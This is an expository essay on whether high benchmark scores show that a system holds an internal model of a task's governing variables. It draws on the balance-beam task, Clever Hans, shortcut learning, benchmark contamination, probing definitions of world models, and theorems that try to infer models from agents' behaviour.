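# Whether benchmark success shows an internal model of the variables that govern a task

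## What a high score leaves open

A balance beam is a bar that rests on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. An experimenter hangs weights on one peg on each side, holds the bar level, and asks a child which side will go down on release. The answer depends on four numbers: the weight and its distance from the support on each side. Schmidt and Ling, in their work on how children master the task, give a rule that is always correct. The torque on each side is the weight multiplied by its distance, and the side with the larger torque goes down. If the torques are equal, the beam balances.

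Weight and distance are the governing variables of this task, the quantities that, together with a rule, determine the right answer to every item. A child who answers correctly may be keeping track of both and combining them, or may be reaching the same answers another way. The same doubt applies to an animal that performs well in an experiment, and to an AI system that does well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Psychologists would call this a doubt about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The question is whether a successful system has an internal model, something inside it that varies with the governing variables and that it uses to produce its answers. Many papers call this a "world model".

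Suppose a balance-beam test has 100 items. Only the weights differ in 40 of them, and only the distances differ in another 40. In the remaining 20, one side has the heavier weight, but the weight on the other side is farther from the fulcrum. The heavier side goes down in half of those 20. Suppose a system taking the test compares the weights and looks at the distances only when the weights are equal.

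| Items | Number | Correct under the weight-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only weight differs | 40 | 40 |
| Only distance differs | 40 | 40 |
| Weight against distance, heavier side goes down | 10 | 10 |
| Weight against distance, lighter side goes down | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The system scores 90 without ever multiplying. That score depends as much on the mix of items as on the rule. If the heavier side had gone down in all 20 conflicting items, the same system would have scored 100. On a test made up only of conflicting items, with the heavier side going down in half of them as before, it would have scored 50. A child who multiplies every time but slips on one item in ten also scores 90. Anyone who compared the ten items each got wrong would start to suspect that the child and the system were using different methods.

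### What a neural network computes

Most of the AI systems that raise this question today are neural networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that any such network implements a decision rule that relates inputs to outputs. The network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum before passing the results to the next layer. The weights in these sums are the network's parameters, which are fixed after training. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are the network's activations, which change with every input.

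A very small network can take the balance-beam test by computing a single sum from the four numbers: five times the difference in weight plus the difference in distance, both taken as left minus right. A positive result means that the left side goes down, a negative result means that the right side does, and zero means balance. If no weight or distance is greater than five, a weight difference of one contributes five to the sum, while the difference in distance contributes at most four. The sum is therefore equivalent to the weight-first rule, and it scores 90. No other multipliers get every arrangement right either. One weight on peg 5 loses to three weights on peg 2 (5 against 6) but beats four weights on peg 1 (5 against 4), and no pair of positive multipliers gives both results. Some pairs of negative multipliers do, but they pick the wrong side whenever only the weights or only the distances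 differ. More layers remove this limit, but training won't necessarily lead the network to multiply weight by distance.

To train a network, developers repeatedly show it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They commonly split their examples at random into a training set and a test set, and use the test set to check the network on items that are new to it but of the same kind. This procedure doesn't specify which rule the developers had in mind, so the network may learn any rule that keeps the error low.

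Most language models behind current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, the network adds information from the lists for earlier tokens to each token's list, in proportions it computes from the lists themselves, and then passes the result through ordinary weighted sums. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train the model on next-token prediction, adjusting it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a given stretch of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a new, usually smaller, set of examples, such as the questions and answers of one exam.

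### Five ways to the same score

Next-token training uses enormous amounts of public text, and many benchmarks are public, so the simplest explanation of a high score is that the system has memorised the answers. In the beam task, if each side carries one to five weights on one of five pegs, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 arrangements. A system could get them all right by looking up 625 stored answers, without comparing the two sides.

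OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorised answers in a benchmark of 500 problems from public software projects, in which a model has to write the repair for each problem. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some of the tasks. Google's model did so for one task from little more than the identification number. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks there are broken, a separate fault that makes low scores hard to interpret as well.

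Memory may not account for all of a high score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7.0 percentage points of accuracy, and 19.8 points in law and in ethics, when the surface form of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, changed. Losses of this size would still leave most of a high score intact.

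A system that follows a misleading cue can score as well as one that has stored the answers, as long as the cue accompanies the right answer. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s and that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In another series, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

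Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst found that he could control the horse's responses by making the movements deliberately. Hans's near-perfect scores therefore depended on the questioner's arithmetic.

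Geirhos and colleagues built the same situation for a small network that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. It could also have passed the original test by using shape or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), so its score on that test did not show whether it had learned to use location, shape or pixel count.

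That example was a toy, but frontier models in 2026 still pass tests by routes the designers did not intend. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on the questions from six image benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The team also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the accuracy retained on multiple-choice questions must come from lucky guesses, which the ratio does not correct for. These results don't establish that a model ignores an image when it has one, but they do mean that a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the model used the images.

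The usual safeguard is to ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right. This would miss some questions that can be answered without the image, because accuracy fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told the models that they were guessing. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on the test's own text and measuring how much it improves. On two benchmarks with questions built from templates, this training raised the score of a model that saw no images by 17.9 and 13.1 points. It added little on MMMU, a benchmark that relies on academic knowledge, but OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Models can probably answer from the phrasing on the template-based benchmarks and from general knowledge on MMMU.

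Heuristics are harder to dismiss because they involve some of the right quantities. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on some items without using all the governing variables. For example, the weight-first rule ignores distance on 60 of the 100 items. A system may have many heuristics, each of which works on a different part of the task. *Modeling Cognitive Development on the Balance Scale Task* describes a program from 1983 that started with random predictions and learned from its errors. The program had no concept of torque, but it developed heuristics and went through stages much like those psychologists have found in children. It never became able to predict the beam's behavior completely.

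Adults do something similar while learning the rule. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) gave the problem to 22 university students who did not know the rule. All of them realised early on that both weight and distance mattered, but they still went through a variety of heuristics before they found how to combine the two. So a person can know which variables matter without knowing the rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the insides of several language models of that time as they did basic arithmetic. It found single units that became active when, for example, one of the numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. Combinations of such units explained most of the models' accuracy, and the paper concluded that the models were using neither a robust algorithm nor memory.

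A system can also make no mistakes and still represent something other than what the tester had in mind. A beam tips towards the side where the weights' common centre of gravity lies. A system that kept only the position of this point would get all 625 arrangements right, although that position doesn't determine how much weight hangs on either side. The system could not work out how much weight to add on a given peg to level the beam, because doubling every weight doubles the answer but leaves the centre of gravity in the same place. Whether this counts as a rival explanation or a success depends on which variables the original claim named.

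The system may represent the weight and distance on each side and multiply them. It could do this on some items and rely on memory, a cue or a heuristic on others.

### Where the explanations part company

Which explanation is true matters in practice mainly when future items differ from the test. The table of 625 answers has no entry for a sixth peg. The weight-first rule goes wrong whenever the lighter side goes down, but it can still score well on a test that contains few such items. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

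A model can solve a puzzle with a rule other than the intended one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. They asked three models to write down their rule as well as their answer. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour digit, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least frequent digits and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right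 colour, so its answer was scored as correct despite the unintended rule.

About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 rested on an unintended or wrong rule of this sort, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough because people saw images while the models read digits, and the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. The team also did not test later models. Scores can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. In the same study, o3 working from images stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%.

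*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why people trust exams. It defines an interpretation of a concept as any function that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid. People get a concept wrong in only a few, fairly predictable ways, so an examiner can pick a small set of questions that nobody with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A pass then indicates understanding. This inference applies to a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do, and there are signs that they don't. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but, when asked to write in one, produced lines that did not rhyme. A few well-chosen balance-beam problems might therefore be enough to tell whether a child understands the task but not whether a network does, because nobody has listed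 in advance the wrong rules a network might use.

When a system scores highly, an investigator first has to specify which variables it is supposed to represent and what would count as using them, and then ask whether any amount of success could prove that it does. Behavioural tests come next. They include items on which rival strategies would give different answers, altered versions of the task to see what carries over, checks that the system's answers all fit one model of the environment, and a look at what it learns from a few examples. With a neural network, the investigator can also try to read the variables out of the activations, then change them to see whether the output changes accordingly, and eventually trace the whole computation. It is best to wait until after these steps to judge how much the evidence supports and whether to call the result understanding.

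## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A system that kept track only of the weights' centre of gravity would predict every balance beam correctly. Whether it would have "a model of the task" depends on what the phrase means. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition of a world model. Some people apply the term to programs that generate realistic video but don't represent actions, while a small system that plans well in a simple environment may not qualify because it isn't general enough.

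Testing a claim requires knowing what result would make it false. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that researchers can check by experiment, along with several further conditions.

### Reading a state from the activations

The definition starts with a world, which in one of the paper's examples is a living room with a robot vacuum cleaner. An observation function, here a camera, turns the world into an input, here an image. The first part of the network turns the input into activations, and the rest turns the activations into an output, the commands to the robot's motors. The definition also includes a simplified state of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a model of this state if a simple function can compute it from the activations.

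In symbols, the observation function α takes the world W to the input X. The first part of the network, f₁, takes X to the activations Z, and the second part, f₂, takes Z to the output Y. A function φ takes the world to the simplified state M, and a simple function g takes the activations to M as well. The definition requires that, for every condition w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Looking at the room and marking the robot's position on the plan must give the same answer as running the camera image halfway through the network and applying g to the result.

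Without the word "simple", every network would pass, because a tester could pick any function of the activations and declare its result to be the state. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, gives another reason for the restriction, which is that a deep network used as g might work out the state on its own. The tester therefore has to name a class of functions in advance, usually linear functions, which are weighted sums of the activations. The function φ has to be simple too, which in practice often means that a person can describe it or label examples of it. A probe is a small predictor trained to do the job of g, and a variable is decodable if a probe can read it, whether or not the network uses it.

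The main example in Li and colleagues is a "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network to predict text one character at a time on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which ones were favourable. The neuron, one of the network's 4,096 units, took clearly different values for positive and negative film reviews. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

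| Part of the definition | Sentiment neuron | Balance beam |
|---|---|---|
| World (W) | Reviewers and their feelings | A beam with weights on it |
| Observation (α) | Writing and collecting reviews | Counting weights and pegs |
| Input (X) | Text of a review | Four numbers |
| Activations (Z) | Values of 4,096 units | Values at one layer |
| Output (Y) | Prediction of the next character | Scores for left, right and balance |
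| Simplified state (M) | The writer's sentiment | Torque on each side |
| Simple function (g) | The value of one unit | A weighted sum for each torque |

### Learned and emergent models

If a simple function can read the state directly from the input, finding the state in the activations shows only that the network preserved it. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same result.

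For the sentiment neuron, g uses a single unit. The comparable function of the input would use a single character, which cannot reveal a reviewer's mood. But a tester could also describe a review by the words and short phrases it contains. Radford and colleagues quote a score of 91.87% on the same film reviews for an older classifier of that kind, less than half a point below the sentiment neuron. That classifier combines many features, so it isn't as simple as reading one unit. Still, the result shows how much the claim that the network "learned" sentiment depends on the comparison the tester chooses.

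A state may also be in the activations because it is the answer the network was trained to give. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to compute their sentiment somewhere, so finding it just before the output would be unsurprising. Li and colleagues call an internal model *emergent* if no simple function can compute the state from the output. The sentiment neuron is a good candidate, since its network only predicts the next character. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

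### When the input already contains the state

An input can contain more information than it appears to. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and a set of neighbours, so their names tend to appear near the same words. GloVe and Word2Vec use these co-occurrence counts to give each word a static embedding, a list of numbers that is computed once from a whole body of text and stays the same in every sentence. Li and colleagues point out that the counts alone contain a rough linear model of geography.

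Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model from 2023. Their probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on places not used for training. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for predictions from static embeddings of the words in each place's name. Embeddings for whole Wikipedia articles, which keep places with the same name apart, raised this to 0.79. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, did no better than 0.79.

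Llama-2 was still more precise, with half of its predictions within 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article embeddings. But most of its advantage over the word embeddings came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96, so even a very high R² is little evidence that a network can place two towns in the same country correctly relative to each other.

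*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why simple counts produce such orderly maps. The team proved that the embeddings of the months form a loop in calendar order if how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. By the same reasoning, historical years form a curve and a linear probe can read the coordinates of places. The loop remained even when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the frequency of many other words also varies with the time of year.

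A language model receives the name of a city as tokens, without these counts, so it had to learn the statistics during training. In the everyday sense, then, it did learn where the cities are. But a map in its activations is not by itself evidence that it did anything more elaborate than learn which words occur together.

The other trivial case concerns systems that change over time. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and its velocity. Suppose a network receives only the angle, at regular intervals, and learns to predict the next one. Finding the velocity in its activations would be unremarkable, because a linear probe could have read the velocity from the input. The difference between two successive angles is a weighted sum of them, and it is nearly proportional to the velocity.

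Takens's theorem generalizes this to systems whose state consists of n numbers and changes by a smooth, deterministic rule. If we record a single number at each step, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive records determines the full state. For the pendulum, five angles are enough. The function that recovers the state from the window is smooth, but it may be far from linear. A tester should therefore train the same kind of probe on the window and on the activations, and claim a learned model only if the probe does clearly better on the activations.

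### Whether the network uses the state

A model can be both learned and emergent and still have nothing to do with the network's answers. The state might sit in one half of a layer's units while later layers use only the other half. To rule this out, Li and colleagues require a *causal* model to predict some aspect of the output. Let A be that aspect, h the function that extracts it from the output, and φ₂ a function from the state to A. Then, for activations z,

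h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

This should also hold for activations that no ordinary input produces. Researchers can create these by intervention, which means deliberately changing activations to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while their network generated reviews. Here A is the sentiment of the generated text. The reviews were favourable at 1 and unfavourable at −1, although some of the unfavourable ones also contained positive sentences. Li and colleagues accept this as evidence of a causal model, but note that a 2019 paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, with unclear results.

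An internal model is *causally complete* if its state determines the network's entire output. The sentiment neuron does not meet this standard because it does not determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete model of the world inside ChatGPT. Finding a causally complete model may be possible in small networks with one narrow task, such as adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

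A general-purpose system may also have a model of one subject and none of another. Li and colleagues call a model *local* if it holds for only some states of the world. Their example is a 2021 study of language models tuned on a few narrow kinds of text. Andreas, who worked on the study, describes one kind, which lists beakers and their contents and then gives instructions to pour, empty and mix them. A linear probe could often recover a beaker's contents after the instructions from the activations. The study gave no evidence that this model of the beakers had any effect when the text was about something else.

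### Defining a model by behaviour

All of these conditions require access to activations, which nobody has for a child and outside researchers often don't have for a commercial AI system. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that depends only on behaviour. The tester again names a set of states and a function that assigns each input to one of them. A system has the model if it treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had proposed behavioural measures for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

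The original task is often too coarse to show whether a system distinguishes between states. A beam with torques of 6 and 4 gets the same answer as one with torques of 20 and 1, even from someone who knows all four torques. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by teaching the system many new tasks, each from a few examples, in which the right output depends only on the state. If the system has the model, its answers on new inputs should also depend on the state, even though the examples fit other rules too.

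Li and colleagues prefer to examine a system's internals because a perfect score can come from a lookup table. They think it would be unhelpful to say that a program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position has a model of the game. They add that people who argue about world models usually want to know how a system works and whether its success will extend beyond the test. Finding a causal model also gives engineers something to adjust when they want a different output. The lookup table is a stronger objection to judging a system by its accuracy on one task than to the 2025 definition, because a table of old answers doesn't help with a new task.

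Vafa and colleagues support behavioural tests by pointing out that probes may be able to read many different states from the same activations without showing which of them the network uses. A probe's result can also depend on how the tester writes down the state. In the board game Othello, the tester can record each disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Both records describe the same position, but probes gave different results for them. For a behavioural test, the tester only needs to know whether two inputs share a state, so this choice makes no difference.

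An intervention can answer the first of these objections, because it shows whether the output depends on the state that the probe reads. The second is harder to answer, because a network might use the right state in a form that no function in the tester's chosen class can read, and the internal definition would then miss it. The behavioural definition has the opposite weakness, because it can establish that a system sorts inputs correctly without showing what inside the system does the sorting. If an internal model has to be something that the system uses, good behaviour is evidence of an internal model but is not the same as having one. Behaviour may be the best evidence available for a child or an animal, but with an open network a researcher can check the internal state as well.

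### Storing a state and simulating changes

A model can represent where things are without predicting what will happen to them. Andreas illustrates this with three models of the solar system. A printed map can be used to answer many questions about sizes and distances that nobody wrote down one by one, but it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because the builder fixed the orbits. A full physical simulation can, but it needs far more computation and a more complicated set-up.

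Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on what questions the model can answer and how much work it leaves to the user. He placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries in ordinary text generation, and higher when they had tools or could write out intermediate steps. Anyone making a claim about a language model should therefore specify whether it can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

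Li and colleagues' definition requires only that a network represent the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. On the balance beam, a network could represent the current torques and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone moved a weight one peg outwards. The ability to predict the effects of actions needs a separate claim and test.

### The claim for a balance beam

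Suppose a network predicts how a balance beam will tip. It receives four numbers, the weight and distance on each side, and gives a score to each of the three possible answers. The tester first has to choose the variables. Weight and distance are a poor choice because they are the input, so the network would not have learned a model of them. They would be a reasonable choice if the network received photographs of the beam. The direction in which the beam tips is also a poor choice because it is the answer, so a model of it would not be emergent. The torque on each side avoids both problems. If the tester names both torques, a system that keeps only the centre of gravity counts as a rival explanation for this claim.

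The tester should name the layer in advance, and the function g should be linear, because a probe that could multiply could compute the torques itself from any layer that preserved the four inputs. Even a linear probe gains flexibility if the layer has many more units than the input has numbers. Li and colleagues suggest comparing it with a probe on a random function of the input.

How accurate the probe has to be is less obvious. With one to five weights on one of five pegs, the expression

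3 × weight + 3 × distance − 9

predicts the torque on a side with an R² of 0.90 over all the arrangements. It involves no multiplication of weight by distance, so a probe on the activations that reached 0.90 would be no evidence at all that the network multiplies. Behaviour would not expose the difference easily either. A system that adds weight and distance on each side and picks the larger sum is right on 573 of the 625 arrangements.

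The beaker study had the same difficulty. Andreas reports that the probe recovered the full state of about 75% of the beakers, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumes no beaker ever changes. A later paper showed that tracking which beakers had been emptied is enough to get most of the probe's accuracy. Li and colleagues set no general threshold for a match. They treat an approximate match as evidence of a model that explains part of a system's behaviour and may exist alongside heuristics.

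A strict version of the claim about the beam might specify a threshold of 0.99 and the third layer. Both choices are arbitrary, but the tester has to make them before seeing the results.

| Condition | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe on the third layer gives both torques with an R² of at least 0.99 on new arrangements | A lower R² for either torque |
| Learned | No linear function of the four inputs does as well | An equally good function of the inputs (the best one reaches 0.90) |
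| Emergent | No linear function of the three output scores does as well | An equally good function of the scores |
| Causal | With a right torque of 10, changing the activations so that the left torque reads 12 instead of 6 changes the answer from right to left | The answer stays the same or changes to "balance" |
| Causally complete | The two torques alone determine the scores | Activations with the same torques but different scores |
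| Local | The claim covers one to five weights on pegs 1 to 5 | A failure within that range, but not one on peg 6 |

The small network that follows the weight-first rule fails the first row because a linear probe on the single sum it computes predicts the torque on either side with an R² of 0.31. A network could also pass the first four rows and fail the fifth, for example if it used the torques on most arrangements but chose the heavier side when the torques were close.

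For a child, the claim has to be about behaviour. An experimenter could attach to the beam a lamp that lights up for some pairs of torques and not for others, show the child a few examples, and ask her about new arrangements. If the other side is unchanged, she should predict the same result for two weights on peg 3 as for three weights on peg 2, since the torque is 6 in both cases. Over many such lamps, she should sometimes predict a different result for one weight on peg 5. If her answers consistently followed the number of weights instead, that would be evidence against the claim that she represents the torques, however well she had done on the original test.

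## Whether success alone can prove an internal model

If a system could not succeed at a task without an internal model, success alone would show that it had one, and no probes or other evidence would be needed. Researchers have tried to prove claims like this since at least 1970. The recent theorems prove far more than the first one did, but they assume conditions that ordinary tests don't meet.

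### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator, such as an airport control tower, responds to events in the rest of a system, such as the positions of aircraft. The event s and the response r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

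Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum chooses its response to each event s by a fixed rule, r = h(s). If a regulator gives different responses to the same event, and those responses lead to different outcomes, then shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, h, a model of the system.

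However, h may ignore the system completely. Suppose a room has a shutter that, when closed, keeps the temperature at 15 degrees in any weather. A regulator that always closes the shutter is optimal, but its rule assigns the same response to sunshine and snow, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, and *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematical paper its author has seen. The theorem also doesn't require good outcomes, so a regulator would also be optimal if closing the shutter always kept the room at freezing point.

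Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, but they still concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. That conclusion doesn't follow if a model has to vary with the state of the environment. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove a different result, about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, but the regulator itself does not use that interpretation.

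### Agents that adapt to changes

Closing the shutter works because the best response is always the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) exclude such cases by assuming that the best way of deciding differs between some possible environments. Their agent makes a single decision based on some observations, and its reward depends on the decision and the environment. They assume that the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the reward. They also assume that the agent decides well after a large set of changes to the environment, including every change that replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, and every random mixture of such changes.

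For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions across all the changes determine which of the variables that affect the reward cause which others, and with what probabilities. The proof looks for the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether a gate is open, and the gate is normally open 20% of the time. An experimenter announces that she will force it open with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The gate will then be open with probability

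q + (1 − q) × 0.2,

which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An agent that switches its bet from "closed" to "open" at that point has revealed the 20%, because an observer can solve the equation backwards. If the switching point moves when the experimenter also turns off a nearby pump, then the pump influences the gate.

If an agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the probabilities recovered from it contain an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. The words "almost all" exclude some finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average. More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose actions change the environment in ways that matter later, as a robot's usually do.

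### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study agents of that kind. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in. By a world model they mean an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error, which is closer to a simulation of the environment than to a record of its current state.

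The agent is a policy, a rule that picks an action given the history so far and a goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The theorem says that an observer can then work out each transition probability P from the policy alone, with an estimate P̂ that satisfies

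|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot is in a building with a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. The robot can press a green button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it more than k times in ten pushes. It has to choose a button before the first push, so its choice shows which result it is aiming for.

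| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 3. An observer can divide 3 by the 10 pushes to estimate the probability as 0.3, without watching the door or looking inside the robot. This estimate happens to be exact, but the robot would have switched at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, it would switch at k = 30, and the range would narrow to about 0.296 to 0.306.

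Failures make the switching point less exact. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the green button as early as k = 2, because a 38% chance of success is more than half of 62%. It may also wait, but no later than k = 4, so the estimate must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 pushes, a robot with the same failure rate must switch between k = 28 and k = 32.

The theorem's general bound on the error for the door is looser. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the button counts as one subgoal and each push counts as two (getting to the door and pushing it, then the result).

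| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep to give the same guarantee as an agent that never falls short. But any failure rate below 1 still gives a guarantee, so even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must have a policy that encodes accurate probabilities. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability itself.

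Richens and colleagues also prove that success at goals that require only reaching the right next state does not guarantee that an agent has a model of the transition probabilities. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal for such goals, whatever those probabilities were, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of any one probability.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error was only 0.031 for the agents with the most training at the greatest depths, compared with 0.171 for those with the least training at the smallest depth. But these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment is good evidence that the method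 can recover an existing model, but it can't show that agents built in other ways acquire one.

### Random choices and average scores

The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose a button and then carried out its choice perfectly would succeed half the time for every k. Its failure rate on these goals would never be above 0.5, yet no one could learn anything about the door from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is weaker than for a deterministic agent.

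Another demanding assumption is that the failure rate holds for every goal. A benchmark reports an average, and a good average can hide complete failure on some items. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) shows that a low average failure rate is enough, provided the average is over a specified set of goals like the ones with the buttons. But his bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate, however long the goals are. For agents that see only part of the state, he proves that memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions, to the extent that the test goals depend on them. He doesn't recover the transition probabilities for these agents.

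### A machine with every answer stored

These theorems try to infer a model from behaviour, but an older argument in philosophy holds that no amount of good behaviour could reveal what produced it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine for an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge types messages to a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. After each new message from the judge, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.

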